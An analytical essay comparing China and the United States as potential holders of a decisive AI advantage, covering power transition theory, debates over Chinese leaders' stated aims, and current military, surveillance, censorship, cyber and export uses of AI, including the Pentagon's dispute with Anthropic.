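In *The Dangers of Peak China*, Beckley (2023) examines every case since the 1870s in which a fast-growing great power suffered a long slowdown. He reports that none of these states became milder. Most suppressed dissent at home and expanded abroad, either to secure markets and raw materials or to seize territory.

| State | Slowdown | What it did, according to Beckley |
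|---|---|---|
| United States | 1880s onward | Raised tariffs, built a large navy, seized territory |
| Russia | Around 1900 | Occupied parts of Manchuria and Korea |
| Germany and Japan | Between the world wars | Conquered neighbors for land and resources |
| Japan | 1970s | Relied on trade, investment and diplomacy |
| Russia | After 2008 | Pressed its neighbors into a customs union, annexed Crimea |

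Beckley thinks a country's method of expansion depends on whether it can sell its goods in open markets. Japan could do so in the 1970s but not in the 1930s, when other countries had closed their markets, and it behaved differently in the two periods. He also expects autocracies to be more violent, because their rulers and large industrial firms depend on each other and can make everyone else pay for expansion. He considers China a high-risk case because it is an autocracy facing growing trade barriers. During the 2010s, its growth rate fell by more than half, and it built warships faster than any country had since the Second World War and put military installations on disputed reefs.

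#### Weaknesses in the evidence

Allison's case file suggests that fast-growing states were not patient, which makes Beckley's comparison less convincing. Prussia fought Denmark, Austria and France within seven years while its industry was overtaking France's. Japan attacked China in 1894, in the middle of a period when its output nearly tripled, according to the file. Nearly every boom ends, so a researcher who looks at the years after booms will always find some aggression. The useful comparison is between the rate of aggression in those years and the rate during the booms.

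The timing also fits the theory only loosely. The German economy was growing quickly when Hitler invaded Poland in 1939, and the American depression of the 1890s had ended before the war with Spain. Beckley can answer that a slump has lasting effects on who governs and what they want. That is believable for Germany, where the slump helped bring Hitler to power. But if aggression can come during the slump or ten years later, the theory is hard to test.

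China's growth rate fell in the 2010s, but its economy and navy kept growing relative to those of its neighbors. The theory that states use more force as they become stronger would therefore also predict the same behavior at sea.

In *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War* (2023), Fravel disputed part of the argument, writing that China's leaders have not generally started conflicts to distract people from trouble at home, and have often been more willing to compromise abroad at such times. In the early 1960s, after a famine that killed tens of millions, China settled its borders with several neighbors. But it also went to war with India in 1962, and Fravel himself has found that China is most willing to use force when its position in a territorial dispute is getting worse. This resembles Beckley's idea of a closing window, applied to one dispute instead of a whole economy. Evan Medeiros,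 a former White House adviser on Asia, objected in *The Delusion of Peak China* (2024) that Xi does not believe China has peaked. Leaders who expect their country to keep rising have no reason to hurry, even if foreign economists think it has peaked.

#### The end of rising powers

In a Foreign Affairs essay in autumn 2025, Beckley went further and argued that the age of rising powers is ending. He told Tufts Now in 2026 that past rising powers had fast-growing populations that supplied workers and soldiers, and that they industrialized when there were fewer developed competitors. Today, he said, the richest countries are aging and in debt, and production chains that cross many borders make it hard for a newcomer to build a complete industrial base.

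He sees some hope in this. After the First World War, Germany recovered from defeat and fought again within a generation, which would be harder for a country with a shrinking population. Older societies may also be less willing to pay for wars. He also doubts that China could turn its economic size into power in a major crisis, because it depends on imported oil and its debts are more than three times its annual output. But he still calls China a massive threat, because slowing states have tended to spend more on their armed forces and use threats to get through hard times.

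The forecast assumes that nothing will restore rapid growth. The Stimson Center's *Are Rising Powers Over*, a podcast episode about the essay, raises the question of whether the era of transformative discoveries has ended. AI is the obvious reason to think it has not. If machines can replace missing workers and soldiers, an aging population would no longer prevent a country from rising, and a state with a large lead in AI could rise faster than any on record.

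### Conflicting predictions for China and the United States

Power transition theorists usually treat two states as equal when one has between 80 and 120 percent of the other's power. Whether China has reached that range depends on the measure. At market exchange rates, China's economy was about three-quarters the size of the US economy in 2021 and less than two-thirds by 2024, so by this measure the most dangerous period has not begun. Adjusted for price differences between the two countries, China's economy passed 80 percent more than a decade ago and is now about 30 percent larger, so that period has already passed without a war. On the Correlates of War index, China overtook the United States in the 1990s.

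The theories disagree even more about what would happen next.

| Theory | If China speeds up and overtakes the United States | If China slows down and falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| Power transition theory | More danger, if China is dissatisfied | Less danger |
| Allison | More danger, from either side | Less danger |
| Beckley | Less danger while growth lasts | More danger, until China is too weak |
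| Gibler | No effect from the balance of power itself | No effect from the balance of power itself |
| Gill-Tiney | Depends on whether weaker states stay open to both | Depends on whether weaker states stay open to both |

Chan doesn't fit well in either column. He thinks leaders' choices matter more than the balance of power, and that the United States could avoid a war by accepting China's higher status and cutting its support for Taiwan. But he thinks the two countries could still fight for reasons unrelated to a power transition.

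If American export controls kept China several years behind in AI and its economy stagnated, Organski's power transition theory would imply a lower risk of war, because China could no longer hope to win. Beckley would expect the risk to rise for some years, and he warns that American policy could choke China's economy and provoke China over Taiwan without deterring it. Someone who accepts both theories can explain a war whether China falls behind or catches up, but has no basis for saying which is safer.

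## What China's leaders say they want

Power transition theory predicts war only when the rising state is dissatisfied with the existing order, and a count of its past wars can't measure that dissatisfaction. The state's goals would matter most if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, because other states would then be safe only if it wanted nothing it could get by force. Outsiders can't observe what Chinese leaders want, so researchers study what those leaders say.

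### The case that China's aims are limited

In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) challenge the view, common in both American parties, that China wants to expand its territory and replace the United States as the dominant power. They chose sources that present the leadership's views: the *People's Daily* (the newspaper of the CCP's Central Committee), the party's policy magazine *Qiushi*, and speeches by Xi Jinping and other senior officials. They collected about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, then used software and close reading to trace the phrases "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States".

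American analysts often quote the first two as signs of hostility. But according to a review posted by Sinica, a podcast about China, the article shows that "struggle" overwhelmingly refers to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty. *What China Doesn't Want* (2025), a companion essay by the same three scholars, reports that the line about the rising East appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. The scholars read the line as a description of a trend, not a goal, and note that Xi often follows it with the third phrase.

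They also examined 176 speeches from 2012 to 2024 in which Xi referred to the United States, and found that he mostly mentioned it alongside ideas such as cooperation and development. Finally, they closely read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers, in Chinese and English. None expressed a wish for China to become a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

Kang and colleagues conclude that China is a status quo power rather than a revisionist one, with clear, long-standing and limited aims. It cares most about the party's survival, its borders and sovereignty, and foreign trade. They trace its main territorial claims to the Qing dynasty and argue that these claims have not grown as China has become more powerful. The Qing empire covered 13 million square kilometers at its height. The People's Republic covers about 9.4 million and does not claim most of the difference. In the 1960s,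 China gave North Korea more than 500 square kilometers to settle their border.

The Communist Party's claim to Taiwan has been less consistent than China's leaders suggest. In 1936 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the communists would help both Korea and Taiwan win independence from Japan. He may have meant only freedom from Japanese rule, but the party took up its present claim in the 1940s, once Japan's defeat was in sight.

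Some of their readings are also open to dispute. They say that Xi's only remark on foreign policy in his 2021 speech for the party's centenary was to oppose aggression. But Xi also promised to work for "a human community with a shared future". In *What the West fails to grasp about China’s strategy* (2026), Steve Tsang treats this idea of a common destiny for humankind as Xi's strategy to lead the world by winning over developing countries and taking Taiwan. Counting how often Xi uses the phrase can't show which reading is right.

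### Four letters to the editors

Four letters in the journal *International Security* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026, *Correspondence*) dispute both the method and the conclusion of Kang and his co-authors, whose reply was printed with them. The letters are by Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House; Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall; Jamie Gruffydd-Jones; and Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou.

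Ghiselli and Hall object that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Chinese officials use when they attack it. In December 2025, for example, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "a certain major power" of using might to wreck universal principles. Speeches that do name the United States probably include many that Xi gave to American guests or at summits, where it is polite to talk about cooperation.

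Officials can also mention a belief less often when it becomes inconvenient to express. Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser on China, reports in *China's Great Power Vision Comes into Focus* that official news outlets now refer to "American decline" far less often, although most Chinese observers still believe in it. He suggests that the leadership may have toned down the language to avoid provoking President Trump. Another assessment in the same journal, China Leadership Monitor, also finds that the belief has lasted while mentions of it have risen and fallen.

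A different count from the same newspaper gives a less friendly picture. The Wilson Center's *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda* analyzed 1,776 *People's Daily* editorials about America from 2004 to 2023. It found three hostile narratives, one of which presents America as a dangerous hegemon, and all three became more aggressive around 2018. The two results are compatible, because a government can fear a hegemon without wanting to become one. I think the objection about euphemisms seriously weakens the word counts. It weakens the close reading of 290 speeches less, because any competent reader knows which country "a certain major power" is.

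#### Whether the texts conceal aims

Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, makes the more basic objection that the data show what China says it wants, not what it actually wants. The article concedes that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric. It answers that the government teaches these goals in primary schools, so they are at least what the government wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that what the government wants people to believe still isn't the same as what its leaders believe.

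A denial of ambition is weak evidence because ambitious governments issue denials too. Suppose that 95 percent of governments with no wish for hegemony would deny wanting it, and so would 90 percent of those that did want it. An observer who began at even odds would be only 51 percent confident, after hearing the denial, that it was true. The real percentages are unknown, but in China's case they are probably close together. Goldstein (2020), in *China's Grand Strategy under Xi Jinping*, lists repeated reassurance about China's benign intentions as one of the three main elements of Xi's strategy. Imperial Japan called its empire in Asia a "co-prosperity sphere", as a reader pointed out in the comments on a newsletter post that defends the article, Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*

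The post's writer objects that critics believe China's harsh rhetoric and dismiss its peaceful rhetoric. This is a fair complaint about some critics, but there is a reason to treat the two differently. An official trying to reassure foreigners has little to gain from admitting to an aim that alarms them, so an admission is usually stronger evidence than a denial. Threats can be insincere too, since nationalist talk is popular at home.

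The writer adds that peaceful rhetoric constrains the government, because contradicting what it has taught 1.4 billion people would hurt it politically. History suggests that the damage would be small. In 1974 Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations that China would never seek to be a superpower and invited the world to oppose it if it ever bullied others. Five years later he invaded Vietnam, and Chinese schoolbooks still describe the war as a counterattack in self-defense. An attack on Taiwan would not even contradict what the government has taught, because schools teach that Taiwan is Chinese.

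#### Old claims and new risks

Ghiselli's letter also complains that the article seriously overlooks China's clashes with its neighbors. It argues that even if China's goals have not changed, the country's "operational tempo and risk tolerance have risen as its capabilities have grown". In their companion essay, Kang and colleagues say that China often bullies its neighbors and has built military outposts aggressively, but they think the disputes are old and threaten no country's existence.

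Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu, writing in Asia Times, answers that China's claims were already vast when it was too poor to enforce them. They had little room to grow, so it is not reassuring that they haven't grown much. China now does more to enforce them, from building artificial islands in the South China Sea to patrolling near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls. Roy also notices that a qualification excludes Taiwan from the article's claim that China threatens the existence of no country "that it does not already claim sovereignty over".

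Chinese leaders may have become more tolerant of risk, or they may be as cautious as ever but face less danger because a larger navy backs each patrol. Either way, China has pressed the same claims harder as it has grown stronger, and with a lead in AI it could press them harder still. Kang and colleagues present the permanence of China's aims as reassuring, but it also means that a much stronger China would still want Taiwan.

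### Doshi's reading of party documents

Doshi set out the opposing case in *The long game* (2021). He built a database of CCP documents, including memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials, some of which describe closed meetings on foreign policy. He looks for changes in the formal statements that record the party's internal consensus, from the broad "line" down to the "guideline" and the "policy", rather than counting words. He then checks these statements against what the state's institutions and armed forces did. Mastro (2022) singles out this combination of texts and behavior in a review of the book.

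The changes he finds follow shocks that altered the party's view of American power.

1. From 1989, after the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, China quietly tried to blunt American power over it.
2. From 2008, when the financial crisis made the United States look weaker, it began to build its own regional order in Asia.
3. From 2016, after Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Trump, it extended both efforts to the whole world, with the aim of displacing the United States as the leading state by 2049.

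This method handles concealment better than a count of newspaper phrases, although party publishers must have released many of the memoirs, and their editors would have removed anything too revealing. The third stage is the weak part. Paul (2021), in *What Biden's Top China Theorist Gets Wrong*, accepts Doshi's account of China's strategy in Asia but finds the evidence of global ambition thin. Xi's remark that China is moving closer to the world's center stage doesn't show that he wants it to be the only superpower. Paul also thinks Doshi underrates how threatening American dominance looks from Beijing. A state may blunt a rival's power over it to prepare to replace that rival or just to be safe.

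Events since 2021 give Paul's argument some support. Hass finds that China now openly wants to revise the political side of the international order to give less weight to liberal rights and more to the sovereignty of governments. But China has kept its foreign aid roughly flat while the United States retreats, and its state banks have cut lending for foreign infrastructure. Hass concludes that China has not yet shown that it is willing to take on the burdens global leaders have usually carried.

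| | Taiwan | East Asia | The world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Will not give up its claim | Wants its existing claims, not conquest | Wants a larger role in existing institutions |
| Doshi | Wants unification | Wants American forces out and neighbors to defer | Wants to displace the United States as leader |
| Hass | Wants others to treat it as an internal matter | Wants others to accept its claims | Wants a revised political order without the cost of running it |

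None of the three thinks China aims to conquer or govern the United States. Even Doshi describes strategies short of war for displacing a hegemon. If he is right, the most likely dangers of a Chinese lead in AI are coercion and the spread of authoritarian rule, and China's neighbors would suffer most.

### American strategy documents

American leaders sound more ambitious than Chinese leaders. Kang and colleagues point out that American leaders of both parties talk openly about primacy, while Chinese leaders ask only for a world with several centers of power. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Part of the contrast is convention, since Chinese communists have used "hegemony" as a term of abuse for decades and American politicians win applause for promising leadership.

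More recent American documents use milder language. In the December 2025 National Security Strategy, the administration rejected global domination as a goal, said it was predisposed against intervening abroad, and wrote that the Middle East would no longer dominate American foreign policy. In the January 2026 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon said it did not seek to dominate or humiliate China. A researcher who applied Kang and colleagues' method to these passages might well classify the United States as a status quo power too.

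The objections in the four letters also apply here. The Security Strategy also uses a euphemism, "non-Hemispheric competitors", for China and other outside powers that the administration wants to keep out of Latin America. The reassurances soon became less credible too. Within a month of publishing the strategy, the administration had seized Venezuela's president, and within three months it was fighting a large air war against Iran.

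But the same document did contain a warning about Venezuela. It announced a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century policy of keeping other powers out of the Americas, and promised to restore American preeminence there. The Defense Strategy listed access to Greenland and the Panama Canal among the Pentagon's priorities. As with China and Taiwan, the government's demands were a better guide to its behavior than its denials.

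American aims also change more often on paper. Each president issues a new strategy, while China's central demands have outlasted several leaders.

### Aims after a decisive advantage

Governments may hide plans for conquest, but a government that could not carry out a conquest may never have considered one, in which case even its secret files would not reveal its aims. Minran Liu, in *We want to know what China wants* (Pearls and Irritations), suggests that Chinese leaders may not yet know what kind of power China will become. Legro (2007), in *What China Will Want*, argued that a rising state's intentions depend on its leaders' ruling ideas about foreign policy and on whether events seem to confirm those ideas. An overwhelming lead in AI could upset almost any set of ideas.

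Doshi's account supports the same conclusion, because in it the party widens its goals each time American power appears to shrink. American goals have widened too. President McKinley said in his inaugural address in March 1897, "We want no wars of conquest," and he may have meant it. Two years later his army was fighting to keep the Philippines, which had played no part in his election campaign.

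A state's declared aims are a better guide to the least it would do with a decisive advantage than to the most. If China gained such an advantage, it would very probably use it to settle its existing claims, starting with Taiwan. The United States would very probably use one to keep China out of the Americas and behind in technology. Neither government's assurances help much in predicting where it would stop.

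China's leaders care most about keeping the party in power, and Hass reports that they still regard the United States as their top strategic threat. Roy argues that fear for the new regime's survival was perhaps the main reason Mao entered the Korean War. Leaders with the same fear and a decisive advantage might decide to disarm the United States, or to control what Americans could broadcast to China, even if they had no wish to rule the world. An American president who wanted only to be safe from China could reason in the same way.

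## How the two governments use AI now

Both governments already use AI, though it is far weaker than the systems people fear. These uses are more direct evidence of how the governments would use advanced AI than a war in 1979 or a promise in a speech, because today's officials chose them and the tools are early versions of the ones on Amodei's list. But most of the risks of using force remain with present systems, so a government that holds back now may do so only because its AI is not yet good enough.

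### AI in the armed forces

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told a conference that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

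Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop. The average pace doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams work at once. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official who studies surveillance and military technology, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that operators have very little time to check whether a target is legitimate. Requiring human approval is a weak safeguard if operators don't have time to reject a target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* raises the related danger that people will come to trust the system too much.

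On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, killing 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor. Officials confirmed American involvement to several news outlets, which blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its own investigation. Forces without AI have made errors as bad. In 1988, an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thinks that such deaths often begin with a false assumption that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up the same error.

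Earlier experience gives no sign that AI made American strikes more careful. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased with the first use of AI targeting in Somalia. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, since American forces may have changed how they fought there for other reasons.

The war also shows that present military AI is far from providing a decisive strategic advantage. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had struck most of the targets on their list, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with victory.

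#### What China is buying

China has not fought a war with these tools, so the evidence comes from its doctrine, purchases and displays. Its 2019 defense white paper described war as moving toward "intelligentized" forms, in which AI helps find targets, direct forces and control unmanned weapons. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and found that private companies and universities won many of them alongside state-owned arms makers. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download.

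A tender shows what an army wants to buy, but not whether it works. Bresnick had found in an earlier study that Chinese defense experts worried about poor data, weak networks and unreliable systems. Still, the Chinese military seems to want much the same tools as the American military, including targeting software, drone swarms and aids for commanders. The clearest difference is that American forces have used such tools in several operations and Chinese forces have not.

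#### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

Neither the United States nor China bars its own military from using autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive from January 2023 allows them after a review by senior officials, provided that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". China has said since 2018 that it favors a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them narrowly, as weapons that nobody can stop once they start and that kill indiscriminately. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would do little to restrict China.

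Neither government has been consistent in its diplomacy. In 2023 the United States voted for a UN resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, while China abstained. In November 2025 the United States voted against a similar resolution. In February 2026 both countries declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI that about 35 other countries endorsed at a summit in Spain.

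In November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva considered whether to begin negotiating binding rules on AI weapons. Its decisions require consensus, so any one of the 128 member states can block them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russia and the United States weakened the text over several days, until Russia refused even the word "negotiate". Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, and his account does not mention China. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Before the talks, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had named the United States, Israel and Russia among about a dozen opponents of a binding agreement.

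In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement provides no way to verify compliance, but both leaders have a strong interest in keeping it, since neither would want a machine to start a nuclear war. It does not rule out AI in the systems that detect an incoming attack. A president with ten minutes to decide whether to act on such a system's advice would be in a position much like that of Maven's operators.

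### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The fullest evidence of how the American government wants to use AI comes from its dispute with Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the events in detail. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

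In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts.

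American forces had seized Nicolás Maduro six days earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the Maduro raid and the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested the complaint was based on a misunderstanding.

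Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would treat Claude as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

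Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. In March, officials ordered the removal of Claude from military systems within 180 days. Government lawyers later told a court that contractors could still use Claude for non-military work, a narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

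#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government on most points. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum. Its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, so their only remaining argument was that officials could not trust the company.

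The federal appeals court in Washington had deferred more to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

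The majority read the law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it does not work for the military, whatever the motive. Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but it shapes each new version through training, and the military would need new versions. The majority also thought Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down and make a military operation fail.

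Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was meant to address sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. I find her reading more convincing because every company that trains an AI model shapes what it will do, so the majority's definition could apply to any of them.

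On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

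A Chinese company would have had much less room to resist, which is a real difference between the two political systems. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organizations to assist intelligence work, and no Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused the army and then sued.

But a final victory for Anthropic would not restore its restrictions. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, so the courts are deciding only whether the government may punish a company for refusing to help with certain uses of AI. A limit on those uses would have to come from Congress or the Pentagon itself. The surveillance restriction also protected only Americans, and Anthropic's terms already allowed foreign intelligence work.

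### Surveillance and censorship at home

The best-documented use of AI for repression is in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' home visits and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that it treated ordinary behavior, such as avoiding neighbors or using a lot of electricity, as suspicious. According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the party's term for the internment camps, and formally detained another 706.

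That system is old and fairly crude. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of the movements of Uyghurs and other people marked as high-risk. The request doesn't show that the authorities built such a system.

There is some evidence that such tools help to keep order elsewhere in China. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) compared local unrest with police purchases of facial recognition and found that police bought more of it after protests. Conditions that usually bring people onto the streets, such as good weather, then led to fewer protests in places where police had bought more than in places where they had bought less.

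China also censors AI models themselves. Rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test the chatbots with questions they ought to refuse, and a model should refuse at least 95 percent of them. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for training a model to spot sensitive material, including complaints about corrupt police. A language model can recognize a complaint that uses no forbidden word, whereas a human censor has to know what to look for.

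#### The American tools

American agencies use some of the same technologies, mostly on immigrants. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officers choose whom to deport and tracks people who leave. ICE officers also carry Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from a photograph of their face. According to a government document obtained by 404 Media, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. Illinois said in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

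In 2025 the State Department also began using AI to search foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. This is the closest American parallel to Chinese practice, because it punishes people for what they say. The students faced deportation rather than internment in a camp, and courts ordered some of them released.

Police also use facial recognition against citizens. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* counted at least eight wrongful arrests that followed false matches. One of those arrested, Robert Williams, sued Detroit and won a 2024 settlement that bars its police from arresting anyone on a match alone. Later in 2025 the newspaper found that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras, although a city ordinance restricted the practice.

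| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main legal limit | Data protection law of 2021, with wide exceptions for state bodies | The Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, plus state and city laws |
| Largest gap | Cameras in public places are legal for "public security" | No general federal law on facial recognition, and agencies can buy data they would need a warrant to demand |
| Who can enforce it | Courts under the party's leadership | Independent courts, often years later |
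| People with the least protection | Uyghurs, Tibetans, dissidents | Immigrants and foreign visitors |

The two governments' surveillance differs greatly in scale and severity. American agencies have some of the technical means for a system like Xinjiang's, but law, divided government and public resistance are the main barriers to one. Those protections are weakest for people who can't vote. If AI made surveillance much cheaper, the gaps in American law would matter more, as Amodei argued to the Pentagon.

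### Cyber operations

Lists of cyber incidents make China look far more aggressive than the United States. In the tracker kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea sponsored 77 percent of all suspected state operations since 2005. By August 2025, American officials said a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into telecommunications and other networks in about 80 countries. A second Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, hid in American power, water and transport systems, in some cases for at least five years. American agencies believe it was preparing for sabotage in a future war.

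But these lists include only operations that someone discovered, attributed and published, and most of the companies and agencies that do this are in the United States or allied countries. If two states each ran 100 operations, and 30 of the first state's and 3 of the second's became public, a dataset would show the first as ten times as active. Leaked American budget documents recorded 231 offensive cyber operations by American intelligence services in 2011, the *Washington Post* reported in 2013. Public trackers list only a small fraction of those.

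Chinese agencies also publish accusations. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the U.S. National Security Agency of attacking the center that keeps China's official time. Western trackers tend to give such reports less weight, partly because they often contain less technical evidence.

Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay (2020) found that the reports of commercial security firms are also biased. The firms write mostly about attacks on businesses and governments, which can pay them, and neglect attacks on activists and journalists. The American record may therefore look better than it should because operations against states are missing from it, while the Chinese record omits many operations against exiles and dissidents.

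The evidence on sabotage is less one-sided than the totals. The United States and Israel destroyed Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet virus around 2010, and President Trump hinted that American "expertise" had turned off the lights in Caracas during the raid on Maduro. No public evidence shows that China has caused physical damage on that scale through a cyberattack.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, and that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic could detect them because the hackers used its commercial service. According to the court's findings, it can't see how the Pentagon uses the version it supplies, so it couldn't expose American operations in the same way.

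### Sales of surveillance technology

China sells more surveillance technology than the United States, and its customers include more autocracies. Feldstein found in 2019 that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance to 63 countries and American companies to 32. Beraja and colleagues later counted 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy it from China, especially in years of unrest at home. The researchers found no such pattern for American exports.

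A leak in September 2025 showed that Geedge Networks, a company with ties to the creator of China's internet censorship system, had sold similar systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. Amnesty International found that Pakistan's system also used equipment from American and French companies.

The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that American companies had also sold Chinese police much of the technology behind early predictive policing, including in Xinjiang. The US government began restricting sales to Chinese surveillance companies in 2019. US investors have also become a major source of money for commercial spyware, according to the Atlantic Council, although much of that industry is in Israel and Europe.

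Buyers' demand explains much of the trade in AI surveillance. In Feldstein's data, 51 percent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies, mainly because democracies are richer. How a government uses a camera network depends more on its courts and police than on who made the cameras. Chinese sales still matter where a government would not have found another supplier for a censorship system, and this influence would grow if China led in AI.

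### War record or political system

The United States fights more than China and uses AI when it does, so military use of AI matches the two countries' war records. This is partly true by definition, because an army can use targeting software in war only if it is at war. Chinese purchases suggest that China would use much the same tools if it fought. Neither war record nor political system explains cyber operations well, because both states spy on a huge scale. Political system explains exports better than war record does, though companies in both countries have sold to repressive police forces.

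Domestic control is the use of AI that most closely matches the political system, and larger studies support this link. Christian Davenport and David Armstrong (2004) found that repression did not visibly change with more democracy until countries reached a fairly high level of democracy, beyond which it fell. Research on democracies and war has no finding as favorable to democracies when they face autocracies.

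The link between democracy and repression is partly circular, though. Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones (2014) tested how well different factors predict repression in cases not used to fit their models. Measures of democracy predicted some kinds of repression, such as limits on political freedom, much better than others, such as torture and killing. They attribute this to overlapping definitions, since a country that bans opposition parties scores badly on both democracy and repression. Features of the legal system, such as independent courts, also predicted repression well, and circularity is less of a problem for them.

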